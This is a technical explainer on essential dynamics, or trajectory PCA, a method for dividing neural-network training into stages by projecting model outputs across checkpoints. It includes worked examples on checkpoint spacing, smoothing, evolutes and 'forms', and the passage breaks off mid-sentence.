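# Finding training stages from the principal components of a model's outputs

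## What the method does and the ideas it uses

Essential dynamics, or trajectory PCA, is a method for dividing the training of a neural network into stages. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a body of data. A researcher takes copies of the network from many points in its training, runs them all on the same inputs, and treats each copy's outputs as a position in space. These positions form a path when joined in order. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique, reduces the path to two or three dimensions so that it can be drawn. The places where the drawn path changes direction are candidates for the boundaries between stages.

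At each training step, the network processes a small batch of data, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step.

### What a loss curve hides

People who train networks mostly watch the loss, often on data held back from training (the validation loss), but it is a poor guide to what the model is learning. In a training run described in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), the validation loss fell steadily from about 10 to about 1.2 over 10,000 steps. Meanwhile, accuracy on a separate probe task swung between 0.40 and 0.78 until about step 7,000, then settled below 0.20, so the model lost most of a skill it had learned.

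A smooth loss curve can hide sudden improvements because the loss is an average. Suppose a model picks up many skills, each with its own sharp drop in error on the examples that need it. If the drops come at different times, they can add up to a smooth curve, and the more of them there are, the smoother it gets. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tested this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves, which recovered the position of the digit the model had to predict. The skill of carrying a digit appeared only when they also split each example's loss into the parts due to movement along particular directions in parameter space. Looking at examples one by one therefore helps, but one example can depend on several skills, and its loss curve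 combines their effects.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of the language model BERT, describes an earlier case. A variant of BERT trained with one internal structure suppressed improved its use of context in separate jumps, from the longest stretches of text to the shortest, while the validation loss looked smooth. In ordinary BERT the jumps seemed to happen all at once, but that may be because the checkpoints were widely spaced.

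A researcher can test for a skill directly, as with the probe task above, but has to think of the test first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, point out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, so a list of skills drawn up in advance may well leave out the important one. Kangaslahti and colleagues call starting from a chosen skill "top-down". They contrast it with a "bottom-up" search, in which the researcher looks for structure in the training run and interprets it afterwards. Essential dynamics is a bottom-up method.

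### Models, outputs and function space

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and training determines which positions each head draws on. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. At each position, the model outputs a list of logits, one raw score for each token it could predict. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

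Much of the work concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a task using material in its input, without changing its parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, measured it by comparing the loss at early and late positions in a sequence, because a model that learns in context predicts better as the sequence goes on. They trained two kinds of small transformer, one with around 3 million parameters on ordinary text and one with around 50,000 parameters on linear regression. Each regression input was a series of number pairs $(x, y)$ that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model had to predict the $y$ belonging to the last $x$. Every sequence had a new rule, so the model could do well only by working out the rule from the pairs in that sequence. The regression task is artificial, but its best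 possible answers are known exactly, which makes it much easier to tell what a model has learned.

Essential dynamics traces a path through function space. If a model gives $m$ numbers for each of $n$ fixed inputs, these can be joined into one list of $nm$ numbers, which is a point in a space of $nm$ dimensions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used 512 input sequences with 16 predictions in each, so each checkpoint of a model with 2.65 million parameters became one point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The sequence of points from successive checkpoints is the output trajectory.

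The method follows a model's outputs instead of its parameters because networks with very different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two interchangeable neurons along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. In function space, two checkpoints are close together when they behave alike on the chosen inputs. The drawback is that the path reflects only the model's behavior on those inputs. If a skill doesn't affect any of the recorded outputs, the model can acquire it without any change showing up in the path.

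### Principal component analysis

We can't visualize a path in 8,192 dimensions directly, so the method uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the original axes with new ones, called principal components (PCs), each of which is a weighted combination of the original axes. The first PC points in the direction along which the data vary most. Each later PC points in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

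Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate this with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation and gave all nine measurements weights of the same sign, so it represented overall size. The second accounted for 16.7 per cent and contrasted the three length measurements with the heights and widths, so it represented an aspect of shape. Two numbers per tooth therefore captured 95.5 per cent of the variation in the nine measurements.

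For a training run, the checkpoints take the place of the teeth and the recorded outputs take the place of the measurements. Put the outputs in a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per output, and subtract from each column its average. The resulting matrix $X$ has a singular value decomposition

$$X = U \Lambda V^{\top},$$

in which the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular and of unit length, and $\Lambda$ is zero except for the singular values $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal. Everything the method needs comes out of this formula:

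- The $i$-th column of $V$ holds the loadings of component $i$, the weight that each recorded output has in it.
- The $i$-th column of $XV$, which equals $U\Lambda$, holds the PC scores, the position of each checkpoint along component $i$.
- The explained variance of component $i$ is $\lambda_i^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, its share of the total.

Two properties of PCA matter for reading the plots. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the signs are arbitrary, since multiplying a component's loadings and scores by −1 gives an equally valid component. Whether a score rises or falls therefore means nothing by itself, but a reversal in its direction is still a reversal after the signs are flipped. PCA also ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling the checkpoints doesn't change the components. The plot shows the order of training only if the researcher connects the points in that order.

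Suppose, for example, that a model has only two recorded outputs, both of which start at 0 and should end at 1. The model first learns the first output, moving it from 0 to 1 at a constant rate, and then does the same with the second. If the loss is the sum of the two remaining errors, it falls in a straight line from 2 to 0, so it doesn't show when the model switches outputs. The path in function space, however, is an L with a right-angled corner at the switch. For many evenly spaced checkpoints, PCA puts the first component along the diagonal, with 80 per cent of the variance, and the second perpendicular to it, with the other 20 per cent. The score on the first component rises steadily and measures progress. The score on the second is proportional to the difference between the two outputs, so it rises while the model learns the first output, reaches a peak (called a turn) at the switch,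 and falls while the model learns the second.

Each component in this example is a mixture of the two skills, and the useful information is in the turn. Hoogland and colleagues likewise caution that the components of a real model may not be directly interpretable.

### From proteins to neurons to networks

The method takes its name and basic procedure from molecular simulation. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) studied simulations of lysozyme, an enzyme from egg white. They removed the molecule's overall drift and rotation, then applied PCA to the positions of its atoms over time. Using one carbon atom for each link of the protein chain gave 387 coordinates, and 20 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the motion. Using all the atoms gave 3,792 coordinates, and 35 directions accounted for the same share. Along the remaining directions, the molecule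 only jittered about an average position. Amadei and colleagues called the small set of directions the "essential" subspace and suggested that it described the motions relevant to the protein's function.

In *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods*, a review of the field, Hayward (2023) says plainly that this was PCA and that other groups had similar findings around the same time. The term "essential" helped greatly in communicating the idea.

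Neuroscientists use PCA in a similar way to follow the joint activity of many neurons. According to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*, PCA is the most common way to project such recordings into a few dimensions. The review also reports that, across many brain areas and tasks with hundreds of recorded neurons, far fewer dimensions account for most of the variance in their firing.

Barez and colleagues trace the idea in artificial networks to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Elman was following the network through a sentence rather than through training. Carroll and colleagues list work by Olsson and colleagues in 2022 and Mao and colleagues in 2024 as earlier uses of trajectory PCA in deep learning. In February 2024 Hoogland and colleagues adopted the name "essential dynamics" and used the geometry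 of the path through training to look for stage boundaries. The first three components explained 78 per cent of the variance in both their language model and their regression model.

Some of what worked for proteins does not carry over to networks. A protein in equilibrium keeps returning to similar shapes, so a biophysicist can split the simulation in half, run PCA on each half, and check that the main directions agree. Hayward describes this as a standard test of whether the directions are stable. A network goes through training only once, and if training has stages, the two halves should differ, so a mismatch is weak evidence that the components are unreliable. Calling the main components "essential" is also riskier for a network, because PCA ranks directions by variance alone, and a skill that affects only a few of the recorded outputs will contribute little variance however much it matters.

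### What counts as a stage

A stage is a stretch of training in which the model is learning one kind of thing. For example, Hoogland and colleagues' language model learned which token tends to follow which until about step 900, then common phrases of several tokens until step 6,500. Over the next two stages, steps 6,500 to 8,500 and 8,500 to 17,000, it built the attention heads that carry out induction. It spent the remaining steps, up to 50,000, converging. These step numbers come from the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's effective complexity, rather than from the principal components of the model's outputs.

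The definition does not require a stage to be sudden. The best-known examples are sudden, and researchers often call them phase transitions, but the second stage of this model lasted 5,600 steps. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the retitled revision of the same paper, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect the changes in larger models to be even more gradual, with brief pauses between them. A turn is a change of direction, and it can happen without a change of speed, as in the made-up case above, where the model moved at the same rate throughout. A model can also speed up suddenly along a straight line, which produces a sharp drop in the loss but no turn. The breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues look for are points where the change in the loss accelerates most, so they need not always coincide with turns.

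### The order of work

The researcher chooses the inputs, runs every checkpoint on them and records the outputs. PCA converts these outputs into a projected path. The researcher then locates the path's turns from the peaks and troughs of each PC score and from the curvature of one score plotted against another. Each turn has to pass a test, because a path made of purely random steps also produces smooth, regular curves under PCA, a problem Hayward recounts from the protein literature. For each turn that passes, the researcher examines the checkpoints on either side to work out what the model started or stopped learning there.

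## Recording the outputs and computing the components

Carroll and colleagues describe the procedure of essential dynamics in enough detail to copy:

1. Choose the inputs, and decide which of the model's outputs on them to record.
2. Run every checkpoint on those inputs.
3. Write each checkpoint's outputs as one row, always in the same order, and stack the rows into a table.
4. Subtract the column averages, which gives the centred matrix $X$.
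5. Compute the singular value decomposition $X = U\Lambda V^{\top}$ and keep the scores and loadings of the first few components. Any smoothing comes afterwards, on the scores.

The inputs have to be the same at every checkpoint because PCA treats every difference between two rows as a change in the model. With different inputs, even two identical copies of a model would have different coordinates.

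### Using the smaller matrix

Textbook accounts of PCA usually start from the covariance matrix, which has one entry for every pair of columns. That is impractical when there are far more outputs than checkpoints. In the regression experiment of Hoogland and colleagues, each checkpoint produced 81,920 numbers, so the covariance matrix would have had 6.7 billion entries. A smaller matrix, with one entry for every pair of checkpoints, gives the same scores:

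$$XX^{\top} = U\,\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}\,U^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors it stretches without turning. The stretching factors, or eigenvalues, are the squared singular values $\lambda_i^2$. Multiplying the eigenvector $u_i$ by $\lambda_i$ gives the scores on component $i$, and $X^{\top}u_i/\lambda_i$ gives its loadings. The regression experiment had 5,000 checkpoints, so the smaller matrix has 25 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

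Each entry of $XX^{\top}$ is a sum over the recorded outputs, so a program can compute it in batches without holding the whole table in memory. The entries also depend only on the distances between pairs of checkpoints. Most of the choices below are about what should count as a large distance between two checkpoints.

### A worked example

The made-up model from the previous section, which learns one thing and then another, is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $A$ and $B$ be two perpendicular directions of equal length in function space. The model learns $A$ at constant speed for one unit of time, then $B$ for another. If $a$ and $b$ measure its progress on each, then

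- from time 0 to 1, $a = t$ and $b = 0$;
- from time 1 to 2, $a = 1$ and $b = t - 1$.

With many evenly spaced checkpoints, the average of $a$ is 3/4 and the average of $b$ is 1/4. The averages of $a^2$, $b^2$ and $ab$ are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/4. The variances and the covariance follow:

$$\mathrm{var}(a) = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{9}{16} = \tfrac{5}{48}, \qquad \mathrm{var}(b) = \tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{5}{48}, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac{3}{48}.$$

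The covariance matrix is therefore

$$\frac{1}{48}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors point along $A+B$, with eigenvalue 8/48, and along $A-B$, with eigenvalue 2/48. This is the split of 80 and 20 per cent given earlier. The scores are

$$s_1 = \frac{a+b-1}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{t-1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{a-b-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The first score rises in a straight line throughout. The second rises from −0.35 at the start to 0.35 at time 1, the boundary between the two stages, then falls back to −0.35 at time 2.

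PCA could not have separated $A$ from $B$ here, because scores on different components are always uncorrelated across the checkpoints, and progress on $A$ and progress on $B$ have a correlation of 0.6. They are correlated because the model starts on $B$ only once it has finished $A$. Skills that a model learns in sequence will generally be correlated, so a researcher who reads the first component as "the first skill" will usually be wrong, even when the turn is in the right place.

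The smaller matrix gives the same picture. With only three checkpoints, at times 0, 1 and 2, it is

$$XX^{\top} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 & -4 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -4 & -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are proportional to $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(-1, 2, -1)$, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/3. Again, the first score rises steadily and the second peaks in the middle. The shares of variance are 75 and 25 per cent instead of 80 and 20, because three points are a crude sample of the path.

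### Which inputs, and how many

The two experiments that Hoogland and colleagues published in 2024 are useful reference points, as are the regression models that Carroll and colleagues studied in 2025.

| | Language model, 2024 | Regression model, 2024 | Regression models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sequences | 10,000 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Numbers from each sequence | 1 logit | 80, of which 8 are predictions | 16 predictions |
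| Numbers per checkpoint | 10,000 | 81,920 | 8,192 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Checkpoints | 5,000 saved, one every 10 steps; most analyses used one every 100 | 5,000, one every 100 steps | 2,203 per run, some evenly and some logarithmically spaced |

The language model gives 5,000 logits at each of 1,024 positions, so recording every output for 10,000 sequences would produce about 51 billion numbers per checkpoint, which was too many to keep. Hoogland and colleagues instead picked 10,000 outputs at random, each from a different sequence. Neighbouring positions in a text share most of their context and their outputs tend to change together, so it makes sense to spread a fixed number of recorded outputs over as many texts as possible.

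Recording the outputs takes a lot of computing time. Running 10,000 full sequences through one checkpoint means processing about 10 million tokens. For 500 checkpoints the total is 5 billion, as many as the whole training run used, although running a model on a text takes less computation than training on it. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) mentions that researchers comparing many models can reduce the computation by resampling the texts according to how much the log of each text's probability varies from model to model. The same method should work for checkpoints, but it favors texts on which the model changes a lot, so it could make a small skill even harder to find.

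The number of inputs needed depends on how rare the skills are. Carroll and colleagues got stable curves from as few as 16 sequences, but their sequences all posed the same kind of problem, and ordinary text is more varied. If a skill matters for one output in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 outputs will include about ten that show it, and a sample of 500 will probably include none. A researcher can add inputs that call for a particular skill, but this brings back the need to guess in advance what the model will learn.

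The position of an output within its sequence matters too. Carroll and colleagues point out that many regression methods give the same answer once they have enough example pairs, so late predictions don't distinguish between them. One component tracked whether their models had memorised the rules in their training data or learned a general method, and the predictions at positions 3 to 5 had the most weight in it. Averaging over positions can hide changes. When Hoogland and colleagues' regression model first improved at early positions, it temporarily got worse at later ones, and the two changes would partly cancel in an average.

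Hoogland and colleagues also recorded outputs that were never trained. Their regression model outputs five numbers at each of 16 positions, but only eight of these 80 numbers are predictions that enter the loss. The other 72, nine tenths of the columns in the table, change as a side effect of training. They may reveal a reorganisation inside the model that doesn't change its predictions, but they can also produce a turn unrelated to what the model is learning to predict. Carroll and colleagues recorded only the predictions, which is safer if the aim is to find stages in behavior. Running PCA separately on the trained and untrained columns would show which set a turn comes from.

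### Logits, probabilities or losses

A regression model's prediction is a single number, and any change in it is a change in behavior. This is not true of a language model's logits. Adding the same constant $c$ to all the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ at a position leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

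The loss depends only on the probabilities, so $c$ can drift during training. Whenever $c$ changes, a path made of raw logits moves too.

The effect could be large. The language model of Hoogland and colleagues adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each of its 5,000 logits. If training raised all the biases by 0.5, no prediction would change, but each of the 10,000 recorded logits would rise by 0.5, and the model's position in function space would move by $0.5 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 50$. For comparison, the model's score on the first component went from 109 at step 7,000 to −31 at step 17,700. With only one recorded logit per sequence, we cannot tell whether this kind of drift took place.

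Subtracting from each logit the average of all the logits at the same position cancels $c$. Honarvar (2026) did this in *Mode Dynamics* for Pythia-70M, a small language model whose training checkpoints are public. Researchers who store only one logit per position have to compute the average while the model is running, because they cannot recover it later.

Centred logits have a different weakness. If a researcher records every logit, a high explained variance may mostly describe tokens that the model would never choose. Honarvar approximated the model's changes in output using 20 of the 50 directions in which its parameters had moved. The approximation captured about 97 per cent of the variation in the centred logits on 128 test texts, but it did not match the model's top prediction on any of them. All 50,304 logits at each position count equally towards the 97 per cent, while the top prediction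 depends only on the largest. Honarvar decomposed changes in the parameters, whereas essential dynamics decomposes the outputs, but the same problem applies.

Probabilities don't depend on $c$, and they give most weight to the likely tokens. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) reports that Mao and colleagues followed training using probabilities and found that networks of many designs and sizes trace similar low-dimensional paths in the space of probability distributions. But straight-line distances between probabilities barely reflect changes in rare tokens. If a model raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the probability changes by only about 0.001, while its natural logarithm changes by 6.9. Other distance measures weight small probabilities differently.

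A third option is the loss on each token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) applied PCA to these losses. The models' paths changed direction in the same window of training in which in-context learning abruptly improved, except in a one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads. Per-token losses need one number per position and are unaffected by $c$. They miss any change that doesn't affect the probability of the correct token, such as a switch from one wrong answer to another. Still, they seem a better default for a language model than single raw logits, which take up the same space and can drift without changing the model's probabilities.

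*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a text, so that each text contributes a single number. This is compact enough to compare a thousand models, but it is probably too coarse for finding stages, because combining early and late positions can hide gains in in-context learning.

### When to save checkpoints

PCA gives every row the same weight, so a period with more checkpoints has more influence on the components. Evenly spaced checkpoints would put only 1.8 per cent of the rows in the first stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which ended at step 900 of 50,000. Logarithmic spacing, in which each checkpoint's step number is a fixed multiple of the previous one, would put about 63 per cent there.

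It makes sense to use extra checkpoints early in training, because models change fastest then. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured how much the predictions of Pythia models changed between consecutive checkpoints. The changes were much larger during the warm-up at the start of training. After step 10,000, changes between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart stayed within a narrow range, regardless of model size.

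However, logarithmic spacing leaves wide gaps later in training. Hoogland and colleagues warn that such gaps can make a smooth bend look like a sharp corner. In their own run, which had many more checkpoints, they found a rounded bend where the plots of Olsson and colleagues appear to show a corner. Carroll and colleagues therefore saved checkpoints every 100 steps as well as at logarithmically spaced steps.

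In the worked example, the spacing of the checkpoints changes the components, but the second score still peaks at time 1. If three quarters of the checkpoints come from the first unit of time, the first component points along $0.84A + 0.54B$ and the second, which explains 21 per cent of the variance, points along $0.54A - 0.84B$. The peak stays at time 1 for any spacing that puts some checkpoints inside both stages, because the covariance of $a$ and $b$ is then always positive, so the second component combines $A$ and $B$ with opposite signs.

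Spacing matters more in real runs, which involve more than two skills, because it can determine which of them appear in the first few components. Carroll and colleagues got noticeably different curves when they used only the evenly spaced checkpoints. Honarvar varied the spacing in five runs of a small transformer, again decomposing changes in the parameters. With a checkpoint every 100 steps instead of every 1,000, the number of directions needed for 90 per cent of the effect on the outputs rose only from 2 to 3 on average, but the leading directions shifted. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with a different spacing before relying on a turn.

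A researcher can also save checkpoints densely at the start and still give each training step equal weight by using weighted PCA. This method subtracts the weighted average from each column, then multiplies each row by the square root of the number of training steps its checkpoint represents.

### Centring and scaling

Without the subtraction in step 4, the first component would partly describe where the path lies instead of how it moves. In the worked example, the average position is three quarters of the way along $A$ and one quarter of the way along $B$. Skipping the subtraction turns the first component towards that point, to $0.92A + 0.38B$, and raises its apparent share of the variance from 80 to 92 per cent.

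*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* describes a stronger version called double centring, which subtracts each row's average from that row and then centres the columns as usual. A row's average log-probability reflects how well the model predicts overall, so for a training run the first step removes the general improvement and keeps the differences between texts. In the two-output worked example, double centring removes $A+B$ and leaves all the variance in $A-B$. This makes the turn easier to see, but the plot no longer has an axis that measures progress.

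Scaling means dividing each column by its standard deviation, so that every recorded output has the same variance. It is standard practice when the columns are in different units, such as centimetres and kilograms. Logits are all in the same unit, and Carroll and colleagues centre the columns but do not scale them before the decomposition.

Scaling can still make a difference. Suppose learning $B$ moves the outputs only a tenth as far as learning $A$. The second component then has 0.6 per cent of the variance instead of 20. Its score still peaks at the boundary, but in a real run a component that small could easily be lost in the noise. Dividing each column by its standard deviation restores the split of 80 and 20 per cent, but it also enlarges every other column that barely moves, including outputs that only fluctuate at random. With thousands of these in the table, scaling may hide a small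 skill. A sensible approach is to run the analysis first without scaling, then again with it, leaving out the columns whose changes are no larger than their fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next.

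## Locating a turn in the projected path

### Peaks and troughs of the scores

The simplest sign of a turn is a peak or trough in a PC score plotted against training time. It falls at the same checkpoint whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic, and stretching the score axis doesn't move it.

In the worked example with two skills, the second score peaked exactly when the model switched from one to the other. Three skills make the plots harder to read. Suppose a model learns along three perpendicular directions $A$, $B$ and $C$ of equal length, spending one unit of time on each, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure its progress. For many evenly spaced checkpoints, the covariance matrix is

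$$\frac{1}{36}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 7 & 3 \\ 1 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 10/36, 2/36 and 1/36. Apart from constants, the scores are:

- $a + 2b + c$, with 77 per cent of the variance, which rises throughout;
- $a - c$, with 15 per cent, which rises until time 1, stays level until time 2, and then falls;
- $a - b + c$, with 8 per cent, which has a peak at time 1 and a trough at time 2.

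Only the third score has its extrema at the two boundaries. The second has a plateau between times 1 and 2, and a little noise could put its highest point anywhere in that range. Heavy smoothing would put the peak at time 1.5, in the middle of a stage. A researcher who looked only at the second score would then report one turn at the wrong time and miss the two real ones. It is therefore worth checking several scores, including small ones, and treating both ends of a plateau as candidates.

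The position of an extremum also depends on the direction of the component, because a score peaks when the path is moving at right angles to the component. This makes little difference at a sharp corner, but it matters more if the corner in the two-skill example is rounded, so that the path's direction turns steadily from $A$ to $B$ between times 0.9 and 1.1. The score along $A - B$ then peaks at time 1, while the score along $0.54A - 0.84B$, the second component under the uneven checkpoint spacing of the previous section, peaks at about 0.97. A path can also bend without an extremum in any score, if it keeps moving the same way along every component.

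### Smoothing

Real scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so an unsmoothed score has many tiny peaks. The usual remedy is to smooth the scores with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how much distant checkpoints contribute.

Smoothing changes the shape of the path. In the two-skill example, the corner at time 1 has no radius at all. After smoothing, the two coordinates each move at half their full speed at time 1, and the path rounds the corner along a curve of radius

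$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,\sigma \approx 0.89\,\sigma,$$

where the model travels one unit of distance per unit of time. In general, the radius is 0.89 times the distance the model travels in one standard deviation of the kernel. A round, regular bend in a smoothed plot may therefore reflect the kernel rather than the model. To find out, a researcher can repeat the smoothing with a kernel twice as wide. If the radius doubles, the original bend was probably a sharp corner, and if it barely changes, the bend was already round.

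Hoogland and colleagues widened their smoothing kernel over the course of training, raising its standard deviation from 50 to 160 for the language model and from 15 to 60 for the regression model. The paper doesn't give the units. For the regression model they can hardly be training steps, because the checkpoints were 100 steps apart and a kernel with a standard deviation of 15 steps would leave the scores unchanged. If the units are checkpoints, the narrowest regression kernel had a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, longer than that model's whole first stage. Any feature that early in the smoothed plot would then need support from the raw scores.

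A smoothing kernel of fixed width in training steps blurs early changes more than one of fixed width in the logarithm of steps. Points at either end of the run have neighbours on only one side, which can bend the smoothed path where the real one is straight.

Another option is to fit a curve from a chosen mathematical family. *Learning the Geometry of Data* (2026), a review of methods for analysing shapes, describes this approach for shapes that change over time, such as growing organisms. The fitted curve also provides estimates between samples. However, the choice of family limits what a researcher can find. For example, a score modelled as a cubic polynomial in time can have at most two extrema, regardless of how many training stages there were.

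### Osculating circles and the evolute

A bend in a plot of two scores can be easy to see even when neither score has an extremum there. To locate such bends, Hoogland and colleagues used the osculating circle, the circle that fits a curve best at a given point. It passes through the point in the same direction as the curve and has the same curvature, so it is small where the curve bends tightly and large where it is nearly straight. For a path $(x(t), y(t))$, its centre is

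$$(x, y) + \frac{x'^2 + y'^2}{x'y'' - y'x''}\,(-y',\, x'),$$

where a prime means a derivative with respect to time.

As $t$ advances, the centre traces a second curve, called the evolute. The evolute of a circle is a single point. If part of a path stays unusually close to one circle, the centres for that part lie close together, and the centre stops and reverses direction, forming a sharp point, or cusp, in the evolute. The matching point on the original path is a vertex, where the curvature changes from increasing to decreasing, or the reverse.

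The parabola $(t,\, 1 - t^2)$, an example from the same paper, shows how this works. Its first derivatives are $(1, -2t)$ and its second derivatives are $(0, -2)$, so the formula gives the evolute

$$\left(-4t^3,\; \tfrac{1}{2} - 3t^2\right).$$

At $t = 0$, the tip of the parabola, the centre is at $(0, \tfrac12)$ and the radius is $\tfrac12$. The evolute has a cusp there because the derivatives of both its coordinates are zero and its vertical coordinate rises to $\tfrac12$ and then falls. A later line in the paper gives the centre as $(0, 1)$, but that is the tip. ThatsMaths' *The Evolute* (2018) draws the same construction for the upward-opening parabola $(t, t^2)$, whose evolute also has its cusp at $(0, \tfrac12)$.

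The squared distance from the centre to the parabola shows how closely the curve follows the circle:

$$t^2 + \left(\tfrac12 - t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac14 + t^4.$$

At $t = 0.1$ the squared distance from the circle's centre has changed by only 0.0001, while the squared distance from the origin has changed by about 0.01. Hoogland and colleagues express this closeness as an order of contact. A path has contact of order 4 with a circle if the first three derivatives of its squared distance from the centre are zero. The first two are zero for every osculating circle, but the third is zero only at a vertex.

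*Vertices* (2001), a chapter of a geometry textbook, notes that a curve's vertices are often invisible on the curve but obvious on its evolute, and that two curves that look alike can have very different evolutes. This sensitivity helps when the curve is exact but causes problems when it is noisy. *How regular is the evolute of a plane curve?* (2025) states that an evolute is generally one order less smooth than the original curve, so roughness that is hard to see in the path can become obvious in the evolute.

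Finding a cusp on an evolute requires third derivatives of the scores, and differentiation amplifies noise. If the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next, doubling the width of the smoothing kernel divides the noise in a smoothed score by 1.4, in its second derivative by 5.7, and in its third derivative by 11. A kernel that makes the scores look clean may therefore be much too narrow for the evolute. A wide enough kernel may merge neighbouring turns.

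Vertices can mislead in two other ways. First, only vertices where the curvature is highest are candidates for turns, but some vertices are where it is lowest. An ellipse has four vertices, two at its pointed ends and two in the middle of its flatter sides, and all four produce cusps on the evolute. Second, vertices move when one axis is stretched, as when a circle becomes an ellipse. A plot with unequal scales, or scores that software has rescaled to equal variance, will therefore put the vertices in the wrong places. Rescaling an axis doesn't change which points on the path are extrema.

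### Forms

Three components give three plots of score pairs: the first against the second, the first against the third, and the second against the third. Hoogland and colleagues disregarded a bend that appeared in only one plot, since smoothing might have produced it. They accepted a time only if all three plots had a vertex or a cusp then and the centres of the three circles agreed. At a cusp, they used the cusp itself as the centre. Each plot gives two coordinates of a centre, and all six numbers have to match a single point $Q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$. They called the time and the point together a form, and found two forms in the language model and four in the regression model.

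A common account of learning in stages motivated the search for such points. In this account, the model passes close to a series of critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. The model slows down near each one, and the loss levels off. The language model's test loss had no clear plateaus, so Hoogland and colleagues proposed that the model was reaching something like a critical point for only part of its data.

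They illustrated the idea with a toy model. Suppose there is a heuristic $h$ for some set of inputs $J$, a rule that isn't the best possible but that the model can learn quickly. For example, a language model might learn to predict the most common next token on texts where the right answer actually depends on something much earlier. If the parameters can move towards $h$ much more easily than from $h$ towards the correct answers $f^*$, then the gradient of the loss is approximately the gradient of a sum of two parts:

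$$E(w) = \sum_{x \in J} \lVert f_w(x) - h(x) \rVert^2, \qquad S(w) = \sum_{x \notin J} \lVert f_w(x) - f^*(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $f_w$ is the function that the model computes with parameters $w$. The model reduces $E$ quickly and $S$ slowly. At some time $t_0$ it has got all it can from the heuristic, so $E$ reaches a minimum while $S$ continues to fall. The total loss may then show nothing unusual. If the minimum of $E$ is flat enough that its first three derivatives are zero, the path has contact of order 4 with a sphere around $h$, at least in the part of function space that covers the inputs in $J$.

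The toy model shows that a stage of learning could produce a form, but the flatness is an extra assumption, since a quantity that falls to a minimum usually has a non-zero second derivative there. The heuristic also concerns only the inputs in $J$, while PCA uses all the inputs, so a form in the plots need not correspond to such a heuristic.

To check their forms without smoothing, Hoogland and colleagues computed the squared distance from each checkpoint's outputs to the point $Q$. They called this distance the form potential and plotted it over training. Each potential they plotted had a flat bottom, which they took as evidence that the model was orbiting $Q$. These flat stretches are long, so the potential by itself gives only a rough date. The one for the language model's second form lasted 7,500 steps, and the vertex came 200 steps after it began.

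A potential can also be flat because the model has almost stopped moving. Its distance from every fixed point is then nearly constant, not just its distance from $Q$. Plotting the potential against the distance the model has travelled, instead of against time, would distinguish slowing down from orbiting.

### Problems with the definition

The formal definition of a form in the paper is contact of order 4 with a sphere in the space of the plotted components. In a plane this condition picks out special points, but in three dimensions it doesn't. Writing $\gamma(t)$ for the path, the three derivatives are zero when

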